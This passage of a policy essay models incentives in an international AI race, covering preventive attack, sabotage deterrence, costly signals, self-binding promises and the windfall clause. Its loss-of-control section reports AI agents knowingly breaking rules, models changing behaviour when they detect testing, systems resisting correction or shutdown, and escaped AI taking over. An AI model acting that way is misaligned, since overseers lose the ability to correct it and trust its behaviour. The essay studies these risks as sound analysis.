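| War destroys 20% | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| War destroys 30% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| War destroys 30% now, but the leader can later take everything without loss | 7.0 | 1.0 |

A more destructive war makes waiting attractive, partly because the leader will also want to avoid it later. That reason disappears in the last row, where the leader could eventually win for certain without losing anything. The rival would then do better to attack, even if a war today destroyed almost 90% of the value. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* draws a similar distinction. A state with a decisive strategic advantage is almost certain to get its way but may still suffer heavy losses, while a state with what he calls an overwhelming strategic advantage could get its way with almost no losses.

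Speed matters because the leader can compensate its rival for a gradual change. In the first case in the table, the leader's chance of winning rises by 40 percentage points in one year. If it rose by 4 points a year for ten years, the final balance of power would be the same, but the leader could always offer the rival enough to make waiting worthwhile. A lead that widens slowly over decades, as in some of Sytsma's simulations, therefore gives rivals much less reason to attack than an intelligence explosion would.

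### Deterrence by sabotage

Open war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than 30% of what they value, so a frightened rival would probably look for less destructive ways to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect it to use sabotage. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, the threat that rivals will disable the project deters every state from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance. A rival could start with cyberattacks, move on to covert damage to power supplies and cables, and finally fire missiles at data centres.

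Hendrycks and colleagues argue both that this standoff is already the default and that governments should make it more stable. Delaney breaks the first of these claims into three steps and gives his own odds for each, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
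- If both of those hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figure is one analyst's judgement, and multiplying is only accurate if the steps are independent, which they are not entirely. For example, Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate strongly.

Delaney also explains why China might hold back from attacking. It might decide that it will catch up anyway, which is plausible while the gap is only a few months. It might fear escalation, or find no clear moment to act, because the leader could expand its computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. But a threat can deter even without a clear line. Russia does not know which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and Delaney thinks this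 uncertainty makes it more cautious.

A rival also has to know what the leader is doing, and satellites can show a data centre but not which algorithms it runs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal for deterrence by sabotage assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that an earlier proposal, to enforce an AI moratorium with airstrikes, assumed there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Deterrence by sabotage depends on the same assumption.

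How likely states are to attack depends heavily on what their leaders believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash start from the premise that AGI might radically alter the balance of power and set out the variables that shape the risk of attack. Patell and Guest observe that experts disagree widely about how great the danger is. They place Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end and Burdette near the low end, based on an article Burdette wrote with three co-authors on how AI could cause the next big war "and why it probably won't".

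Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in a conflict with the United States. Attacking a nuclear power's AI industry in peacetime, to prevent something that might happen years later, would be a much larger step. The threat to a leading state is therefore uncertain but too serious to ignore, especially if that state's research starts to accelerate.

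### Does the threat give the leader a reason to bind itself?

In the first numerical example, war leaves each side with 8. An agreement to split everything equally would give each side 10, so the leader would gain by binding itself to it, even though its coming advantage is permanent. It would accept a limit on its future power because the alternative is a war it might lose.

The incentive lasts only until the advantage arrives. From the second year, the leader could demand 0.72 a year instead of 0.5, and the rival could no longer do much about it. A leader that wanted to survive the dangerous period would make the promise whether or not it intended to keep it.

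Here the rival, rather than the leader, wants to lock in a binding promise. It expects to decline, so it seeks the promise while it can still threaten the leader, much like the protest movement in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory.

Fearon suggests that the rising state could give up some of its new strength instead of making a promise. If the leader in the example let its chance of winning rise only to 78%, instead of 90%, the rival would expect slightly more than 8 from waiting and would not attack. The leader would get about 11.9, much more than the 8 it could expect from war. European diplomats once followed a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory let other states make gains too. An AI leader could share technology or limit its computing power, but either step would shrink its lead.

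The leader could also respond without binding itself. Delaney mentions hardening data centres, spreading training over many sites and threatening severe retaliation. A leader will prefer these measures if they work and are less burdensome than a binding promise. Secrecy might also help, although a rival that could not see what the leader was doing might assume the worst.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive attack. Patell and Guest add that reassuring rivals would serve American interests, because even a war that the United States won could be extremely damaging to it. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. But the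 United States had a continuing reason to be careful because the Soviet Union could still retaliate, and a permanent AI leader might lose that reason.

### Why an early promise might not last

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling." They call this a strategy of restraint, but many of the measures they examine would be hard to reverse, and those are closer to self-binding as defined here.

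The promise they have in mind is narrow, because a state that respected its rivals' sovereignty could still use its strength to dictate trade terms or settle territorial disputes in its own favour. Fearon's declining state fears a bad peace more than invasion, so a promise not to destroy it might still leave it with much of its motive to attack. The promise would help most if the rival mainly feared for its survival, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

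Even this limited promise faces what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. How a government behaves while other states can resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they no longer can. Growth could also make any penalty for breaking the promise trivial, as in the example of the $1 trillion deposit.

They add a type-shift problem, which is that the government itself may change. Voters can replace a cautious president with an aggressive one, and officials who sincerely oppose domination may change their minds once it becomes easy. In the paper's formal appendix, a rival refrains from attacking only if

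*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

where *p* is the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive, *c* is the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and *V* is what the rival loses if the leader tramples it. If losing its sovereignty would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival will accept a risk of at most 10%.

A permanent lead makes this condition hard to meet because every future government inherits the same opportunity. Suppose an aggressive government has a 5% chance of taking over in each four-year presidential term. The chance that at least one has done so passes 10% in the third term and reaches about 72% after a century. Even if the rival cares less about distant dangers, it cannot expect them to end.

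### Signals that cost something

Diplomats give up almost nothing when they offer reassurance, so it proves little. Patell and Guest therefore examine four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would damage its reputation if broken | Only if the penalty outweighs the gain from domination |
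| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on AI safeguards | No |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The continuing upkeep of those safeguards | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if losing them outweighs the gain from domination |

The formal appendix shows why sunk costs fail as a signal here, even though a state that makes a real sacrifice seems to mean what it says. Suppose the leader would lose 10 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it receives a convincing signal.

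A restrained leader would give up as much as 10 to send such a signal, because avoiding the war saves it that much. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 60, because it also gains the chance to dominate later. If the signal requires a sacrifice of 8, the aggressive leader ends up with 50 − 8 = 42 instead of losing 10. An aggressive leader would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained leader would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it made. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

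The model assumes that an aggressive government is patient and expects its advantage to arrive. A real one might be too short-sighted, or too dependent on nationalist voters, to make a large sacrifice to show goodwill. In that case, a rival could learn something about the leader's intentions from such a sacrifice, but it would be risking its survival on the assumption that an aggressive leader would be impatient.

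Tying hands works better in theory because the leader faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. With the same numbers, a penalty of at least 50 would remove an aggressive leader's reason to dominate, but few real penalties would be that large. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments might want to impose a penalty but lack the power.

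The model gives a restrained leader one way to prove its intentions, but it works only if the lead is insecure. Suppose an aggressive leader fears rivals catching up so much that it would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint were large enough, that leader would refuse to make one, so only restrained leaders would accept the limit. If the lead were permanent even without domination, the aggressive leader would no longer have this fear, and rivals could not tell the two apart this way.

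Domestic law could raise the penalty somewhat. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, meaning attacks designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so similar wording might not cover an automated AI attack that involved no soldiers and was over in a day. Covert operations leave another gap, because a president can delay telling Congress about some of them.

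Changing the rules for secret weapons programmes could also reassure rivals and so help prevent an attack. But announcing the changes might suggest that powerful new weapons were on the way, which could make an attack more likely.

### Commitments built into machines

Reducible costs don't depend on anyone wanting to punish the leader. For example, the United States could place valuable assets in escrow with an independent third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. Computing power may be a better asset than money. The United States could put a large share of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

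The arrangement would not need an end date, because the United States could use the chips throughout. With money, the United States could wait until the last payment was returned and then attack. But the chips would have to be worth more than domination, and a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that risk by preparing to destroy them at the first sign of an attack. The United States would then have to overcome its rival and the host at the same time.

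Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that would make domination impossible or extremely difficult. One example, already discussed, is AI systems that reliably refuse to help subjugate other countries. Other researchers have similarly proposed AI that follows treaties such as the United Nations Charter.

Hardware could impose limits that are harder to remove. Researchers have proposed mechanisms built into AI chips that would prevent systems from acquiring particular dangerous abilities. A system might still excel at medicine or engineering but be unable to design certain weapons. According to a proposal that Patell and Guest cite, these mechanisms may take several years to develop.

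Weapons could carry similar limits. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need evidence that the restriction was real, that nobody could remove it, and that such weapons made up enough of the owner's arsenal. They would also worry that the owner could fake an attack to make its own weapons fire. The owner would worry that an enemy could attack without triggering them.

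A geographical limit would be easier to agree on, because determining a missile's location requires much less judgement than determining who started a war. A missile could, for example, disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. Armed forces already lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, but those locks restrain individual officers and leave the state free to fire.

The leader could also accept a mechanism that damages its own assets if it strikes first, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. For an AI leader, an automatic penalty could be disastrous if an enemy faked the evidence that triggered it. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely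 to accept escrow, active shields or automatic penalties today, and they do not claim that it should.

### What would rivals have to verify?

An AI system that cannot be misused would reassure rivals only if they could inspect the leader's known systems to confirm that they work as claimed, and were confident that the leader had no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of the large computing facilities in the United States.

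Inspections could erode the leader's advantage, because the details that would show a rival how an AI system behaves could also help the rival build one. Those details might also show a saboteur where to attack. The leader could accept some of this risk to avoid war, but it might then prefer to share power openly, which would require less trust.

Dual-use research makes the guarantee harder to define. An AI system that refuses to design weapons might still discover a new material or a better sensor that human engineers could use to build them. Blocking every discovery with a military use would sacrifice much of the value of advanced AI, but if the state blocked only obvious weapons research, rivals would still be exposed to weapons that came from its other research.

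The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of AI, because a system that respects sovereignty might help build a successor that does not. Delaney and Patell and Guest both consider requiring each system to block, or refuse to help build, any successor that lacks the same safeguard. That would take far more reliable control over AI behaviour than developers have now. It would also make AI harder to correct, and the same technique could preserve a badly chosen or malicious rule.

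These obstacles help explain why Delaney doubts that anything the United States did before gaining a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards. Limits built into AI systems are the main exception he considers. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, he nevertheless calls credible commitments probably the most important way to reduce the risk of war over AI. He also suggests research on lie detection, which might show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty when they signed it. It would not help if those leaders later changed their minds or left office.

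### How certain would rivals have to be?

Hendrycks and a co-author take the most pessimistic view of such promises, arguing in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. American assurances, they argue, would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust. They agree that credible reassurance would be very hard if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to trample them. It might then require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs.

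Rivals are unlikely to be so sure. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would use one against them. Delaney estimates that a state that developed superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. In reply, a reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because disarming a nuclear power is so hard.

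A modest promise can make a difference in these conditions. Suppose again that a rival will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. If the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader would then get it, and a 50% chance that the leader would abuse it, the overall risk is 12.5%. A promise that lowers the last figure to 30% brings the risk down to 7.5%, and the rival waits. But if the rival is certain that the leader will get the advantage, the leader has to lower the perceived chance of abuse to 10% or less.

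Promises are therefore most useful early, when the leading state has the least power to restrain. As evidence of a decisive advantage accumulates, the rival's other doubts disappear and the same promise reassures it less, so a promise that prevented an attack one year might not prevent one a few years later.

Rivals might also expect the lead to be temporary, in which case a promise of restraint would have to hold only until they caught up or gained some other source of strength. If the lead is permanent, they can't count on this, so a reliable promise matters more to them, but the leader has less reason to keep its word.

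The small model shows both effects. Binding itself leaves the leader 3 a year worse off while it leads. Suppose its rivals gain the same amount, and the leader decides whether to keep an earlier promise once it has the lead.

| Erosion rate per year | Value to rivals if the leader keeps its promise | Leader's net gain from keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 | +50.8 |
| 10% | 20.7 | +31.7 |
| 4% | 34.1 | +0.5 |
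| 2% | 43.5 | −21.4 |
| 0% | 60 | −60 |

The leader's net gain is the same as in the earlier table. The promise is worth about three times as much to rivals at an erosion rate of zero as at 10%, but at zero the leader no longer has a reason to keep it. The promise would then be credible only if the leader faced a penalty of at least 60 for breaking it, and that penalty did not depend on the rivals' future strength.

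The leader would also have to accept that penalty while its rivals could still threaten it, because once they couldn't, it would have no strategic reason to agree. But hardware guarantees may be several years away, and verification methods are still at an early stage. If the leader gained a decisive advantage before they were ready, it could offer its rivals little more than a promise.

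## Does uncertainty about how long the lead will last restore the incentive?

In the small model, the leading state knows how fast its lead will erode. No government could know this about an AI lead, and some American forecasts of how long the atomic monopoly would last were badly wrong. A state that does not know whether it will stay ahead might bind itself as insurance, even if it thinks decline is unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fire.

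Not knowing when the lead will end strengthens the insurance motive. Suppose the state knew it would lead for exactly 25 years. With the payoffs and the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, binding would yield about 21 less than dominating. Now suppose the state instead faces a 4% chance of losing its lead each year, so that the lead still lasts 25 years on average. Binding then yields slightly more than dominating, because the lead might end within a few years and the state values early protection more than late protection.

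But a state that is unsure when its lead will end may also suspect that it never will, and that suspicion weakens the motive.

### A lead that might be permanent

Suppose the lead is permanent with probability *p*, and otherwise erodes at 10% a year. Binding leaves the state 60 worse off if the lead is permanent and about 31.7 better off if it erodes. On average:

binding minus dominating = 31.7(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 31.7 − 91.7*p*

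Binding is the better choice only if *p* is below about 35%.

If *p* is 50%, the expected result of binding is a loss of about 14. Averaging the two erosion rates gives the wrong answer. The average is 5% a year, which is above the 4% threshold, and a steady rate of 5% would make binding worth about 8.

The average is misleading because it describes only the first year. A lead that erodes at 10% a year will probably be gone within a decade or so, so a state that is still ahead after twenty years has good reason to think its lead is permanent. By then *p* has risen from 50% to 89%, and the chance of losing the lead in the following year has fallen to about 1%. Over the whole future, a 50% chance of each case is worth the same to the state as a lead that erodes at a steady rate of about 2.6% a year.

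A temporary lead that erodes faster gives the state more reason to bind itself, but this effect is limited. Even if a temporary lead were certain to vanish after one year, the state would still lose on average by binding itself if *p* were above 55%.

### Should the state wait until it knows more?

So far the state has had to choose once and for all. Suppose instead that it will learn within a year whether its lead is permanent. It could dominate for that year and then bind itself only if the lead turns out to be temporary.

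If the lead turns out to be temporary, waiting leaves the state 4.6 worse off than binding itself immediately. It gains 3 by waiting, because it gets 10 in the first year instead of 7. But there is a 10% chance that a rival overtakes it before it has any rules to protect it. It would then be 4 a year worse off from the second year onwards, a loss worth 76 today, so the expected loss is 7.6. If the lead turns out to be permanent, waiting leaves the state 60 better off. Waiting is therefore better when 60*p* is greater than 4.6(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the lead is permanent. This happens once *p* exceeds about 7%.

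The table compares both choices with dominating forever.

| Chance that the lead is permanent | Gain from binding now | Gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +31.7 | +27.1 |
| 5% | +27.1 | +25.8 |
| 10% | +22.6 | +24.4 |
| 35% | −0.4 | +17.6 |
| 50% | −14.1 | +13.6 |

When *p* is between 7% and 35%, binding now is better than never binding, but waiting is better still. A state could easily fall in this range. If a government put the chance of an intelligence explosion at about 50%, as in Tadepalli's simulations, and the chance that an explosion would make its lead permanent at 20%, *p* would be about 10%.

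These thresholds depend on the assumptions, as the next table shows. One row represents a strongly risk-averse state that cares about proportional changes, so falling from 6 to 2 is as bad for it as falling from 30 to 10.

| Assumptions | Binding beats dominating forever if *p* is below | Binding now beats waiting if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% erosion, answer after one year | 35% | 7% |
| Answer after five years | 35% | 22% |
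| 20% erosion | 46% | 17% |
| Strong risk aversion | 63% | 20% |
| All three changes together | 69% | 62% |

With all three changes, the state should bind itself immediately even if it thinks its lead is slightly more likely than not to be permanent. Expecting an answer within a year seems optimistic. METR's review of Anthropic, for example, did not settle whether the company's acceleration was a one-time gain.

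A state that gets no such answer, and learns only by seeing whether it is still ahead, has no reason to wait. Each year it stays ahead makes a permanent lead look more likely and binding itself less attractive. If it starts with *p* at 20%, it should bind itself at once, but after eight years in the lead it would no longer want to.

A leader that waits also needs other states to still accept the bargain later. If *p* is 10%, waiting is better than binding now only if the chance that they accept is above about 92%. If *p* is 20%, the chance has to be above 62%. Acceptance may not be that likely. A leader that dominates for a year and then asks for binding rules has revealed that it expects to decline, and the others might prefer to negotiate once it is weaker. They would also have less reason to trust it after a year of domination.

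A state that is unsure how long its lead will last might consider a temporary agreement. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, tested a formal theory on a random sample of international agreements. It found that states are more likely to give an agreement a fixed duration when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk.

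In the small model, however, a short agreement is poor insurance, because the sacrifices usually come before the protection. If the lead erodes at 10% a year, and the protection stops when the agreement does, the agreement must last about 16 years to be worth signing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that the stronger side at renewal will get better terms, so both sides may race to be stronger when the agreement expires. The essay also gives the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as an example in favour of limited terms. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and the review clause may have made agreement possible.

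### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

A state that is already ahead has reason to delay agreeing to rules. Two states that do not know which of them will lead have more reason to agree quickly, because either might later need the rules' protection.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this kind of doubt a "veil of uncertainty", and the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to bargaining between states. Young explains in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) that the veil exists when the parties find it hard to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time. It is less demanding than the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, because states still know who they are. Since they don't know how they will fare, they are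 more willing to accept rules that would be tolerable in any position.

Long-lasting rules usually thicken the veil of uncertainty. According to an essay on Buchanan in the online forum Liberty Matters (2013), anyone who chooses a rule today will live under it in many different roles, sometimes advantaged and sometimes not. It is therefore prudent to choose rules that work well on average. A permanent lead removes this reason for fairness. If one state will hold the strongest position for as long as a rule lasts, extending the rule doesn't make that state less certain of its role. The veil can then come only from uncertainty about who will gain the lead.

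Models of environmental treaties offer some support for agreeing early. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International environmental agreements under uncertainty*, start from an earlier result that countries can sometimes cooperate better before they learn how they will be affected. They propose payments between countries that reduce the harm from learning and may even make learning helpful. Such payments could rescue a bargain over AI only while the weaker state still had something the leader wanted.

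Forethought applies the same logic to the United States and China. In its example, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. Both are strongly averse to risk, in the sense that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to split everything equally would give each 5,000.

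The table shows how this changes as an American victory becomes more likely. The gains from a deal are what is left after each side gets the least it would accept.

| Chance that the United States wins | Smallest share it would accept | Gains from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

The United States would accept an equal split if its chance of winning was at most about 92%, so a deal would not require the two states to be evenly matched. But that threshold depends on how much the states dislike risk. If they were less risk-averse and valued resources by their square root, the United States would refuse an equal split once its chance passed about 70%. If they valued every unit equally, they would gain almost nothing from a deal.

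The governments also have to agree on the odds, and Forethought assumes that they do. If each government were 95% sure of winning, each would demand at least 63% of the resources, and no division could satisfy both. Uncertainty helps only if the governments recognise it, and national pride or secret research programmes could easily make both overconfident.

Forethought concludes that waiting shrinks the expected gains from a deal whatever the starting odds. For example, if the United States has an 80% chance of winning, the gains are 84% of all resources. Suppose that in a year this chance will be either 60% or 100%, with equal probability. The gains would then be either 97% or nothing, an average of about 49%.

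This seems to contradict the small model, in which waiting was often better. The results differ because the small model counts only the leader's payoff and assumes the leader can still make the same bargain after bad news. Forethought counts the gains to both sides, which disappear if the news shows that one side is certain to win. If the division of the gains is fixed, the likely winner can still do better by waiting. Forethought replies that the likely loser could offer the likely winner a larger share to sign early, leaving both better off. That works in principle, but the likely winner would have to believe it could collect the larger share.

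### The windfall clause

Companies could make a similar promise before they know which of them will succeed. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity broadly. Extremely large profits are those that no firm could earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The share donated would rise with the firm's profits, measured relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

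| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and so owes about $488 billion for that year. They estimate that if the firm had a 1% chance of such success when it signed, its total expected cost would be about $649 million. That is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

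The clause's low expected cost also supports the legal case for it. American company directors have to act in their company's interests, but courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew then how valuable the options would become.

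The windfall clause resembles the winner's half of the deal between the United States and China. But a firm that signs alone gets no share of a competitor's profits if it loses, so signing doesn't insure it against losing. It has to be persuaded by goodwill, principle or the low expected cost. The same would be true if several firms signed and the money went to the public. They would have an insurance motive only if the losers received part of the winner's profits.

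A government could make the same kind of promise about national wealth, and it would be similarly cheap while success looked unlikely. But keeping the promise would be expensive if the government won. In the example, the firm's payment for a single year is about 750 times what the whole commitment was expected to cost. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a firm might exploit loopholes, shift its profits through accounting or refuse to pay. They think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this, but that the clause cannot by itself stop deliberate violations. A dominant state would have no court above it, whereas a firm has to answer to courts unless it has become too powerful for them.

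### Would the winner keep its promise?

In Forethought's example, a winner would have 5,000 units if it kept the deal and could have 10,000 if it broke it. A winner certain of success would gain by breaking the deal, however averse to risk it was. But a strongly risk-averse winner would keep the deal if it saw more than about a 7.5% chance that the attempt would fail and leave it with almost nothing. A winner that valued every unit equally would keep the deal only if it saw at least a 50% chance of failure.

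An early deal could therefore survive after one side had pulled ahead, if its victory was not complete. Forethought's proposals for enforcement are meant to prevent a complete victory. The two states could grow in proportion, with each ready to retaliate if the other grew too fast. This requires that each can see what the other is doing, cares about the future, and cannot win by a single breach. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences for a similar reason, to keep both the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable.

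The two states could also build a joint military force, controlled by AI systems designed to enforce the deal, or merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Forethought is unsure whether such measures would work, but is more hopeful than not. They would all have to be in place before either side could win outright, and if one state did gain a permanent decisive advantage, they would have failed.

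What a state shares also matters. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI's benefits in negotiations, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing includes money, medical technology and monitored access to American AI models, none of which greatly changes the balance of power. Power-sharing gives others capabilities or decision rights that do change it. The essay suggests that benefits might be enough to bring other states into a coalition on safe AI development, much as the Marshall Plan strengthened American alliances in Europe. But the United States might have to share power to persuade China to stop developing its most advanced AI.

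Benefits are easier to offer, but many are also easier to withdraw. The United States could cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, whereas money already paid or a hospital already built would remain no matter what the country did later.

The essay also suggests moving in small, reversible steps. China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart if the United States broke its word. Being able to restart would protect China only while it could still catch up. If the American lead reinforced itself during the halt, the option to restart would lose its value, even though China's laboratories and staff were still there.

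Early agreements are also risky because the uncertainty that makes them fair keeps governments from knowing what they are giving away. Forethought suggests letting the parties cancel a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judges that the deal was clearly unwise when they made it. This clause might prevent a disastrous mistake, but it would also give a winner a respectable excuse to abandon the deal.

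### Which doubts favour binding?

When neither side knows who will lead, both have a reason to accept limits. A state that knows its lead is temporary, but not when it will end, has a reason to insure itself against losing it. A state that doesn't know whether its lead will ever end mostly has a reason to wait, unless it strongly dislikes risk or expects to learn only slowly whether the lead will last.

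If American AI research began to accelerate much faster than China's, an American victory and a permanent lead would both look more likely. The United States would then have less to gain from an equal deal and more to gain from waiting. At the end of 2026, the best public Chinese models are only months behind, so the United States still has reason to doubt that it will win. Its incentive to bind itself is probably stronger now than it would be after a few more years of widening its lead.

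## Does the risk of losing control of AI restore the incentive?

A state could stay ahead of every foreign rival and still lose its position to its own AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. A state that lost control of an AI able to defeat any army would be as exposed to it as its enemies. Rendall and colleagues note that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

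A permanent lead does not protect a state from losing control of AI, because that danger does not come from other states. If joint limits on AI development made loss of control less likely, even a state certain of its lead might accept them for its own safety.

### Why racing could raise the risk

Katzke and Futerman start from the main assumption behind an AI race, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this is true, losing control would be both more harmful and more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is.

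Losing control of an AI powerful enough to give a state a decisive advantage would be more harmful than losing control of a weaker one, because nobody could defeat the escaped system. It would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a jump in capability too sudden for rivals to respond. Methods that control one generation of AI might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. A race would also push states to move people and computing power from safety research to building stronger systems.

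Developers reward an AI system for how it behaves in training, but they cannot easily tell why it behaves that way. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour later. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being shut down, so a system might resist correction even if it is not hostile to people.

Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them. They add that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. This is good evidence that developers have imperfect control over current systems, but much weaker evidence about the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, on which experts remain divided.

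Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if a state can pull ahead gradually. They think this is unlikely, but some of Sytsma's simulations produced leads that widened slowly over decades. A state with such a lead would have more time to learn how to control its AI, so its risk of losing control might be much lower.

### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and races only if it expects the other to race. Such a race is often compared instead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The table shows one state's payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's illustration.

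| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than the 10 the state gets if both sides hold back. Here it is worth only 2, because the state would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. With these numbers, the state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be above 50%.

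Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could support a treaty even if they were far from perfect. They think states could verify limits on superintelligence more easily than limits on AI in general, which will be in use throughout the economy and whose military and civilian forms inspectors can hardly separate. A superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres, and nothing would yet depend on superintelligence because it would not have been built. But they acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

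Fear of losing control does not by itself stop a race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A treaty would change its decision only if the treaty brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

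Talk of a race can help start one, because so much depends on what each side expects. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way.

### When would each side hold back?

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race that can be either kind of dilemma. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance, *x*, is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

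A country that accelerates alone improves its prospects by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this is greater than *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to do so.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%. A country that accelerates alone then gains 20 before the shared loss is subtracted. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

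| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

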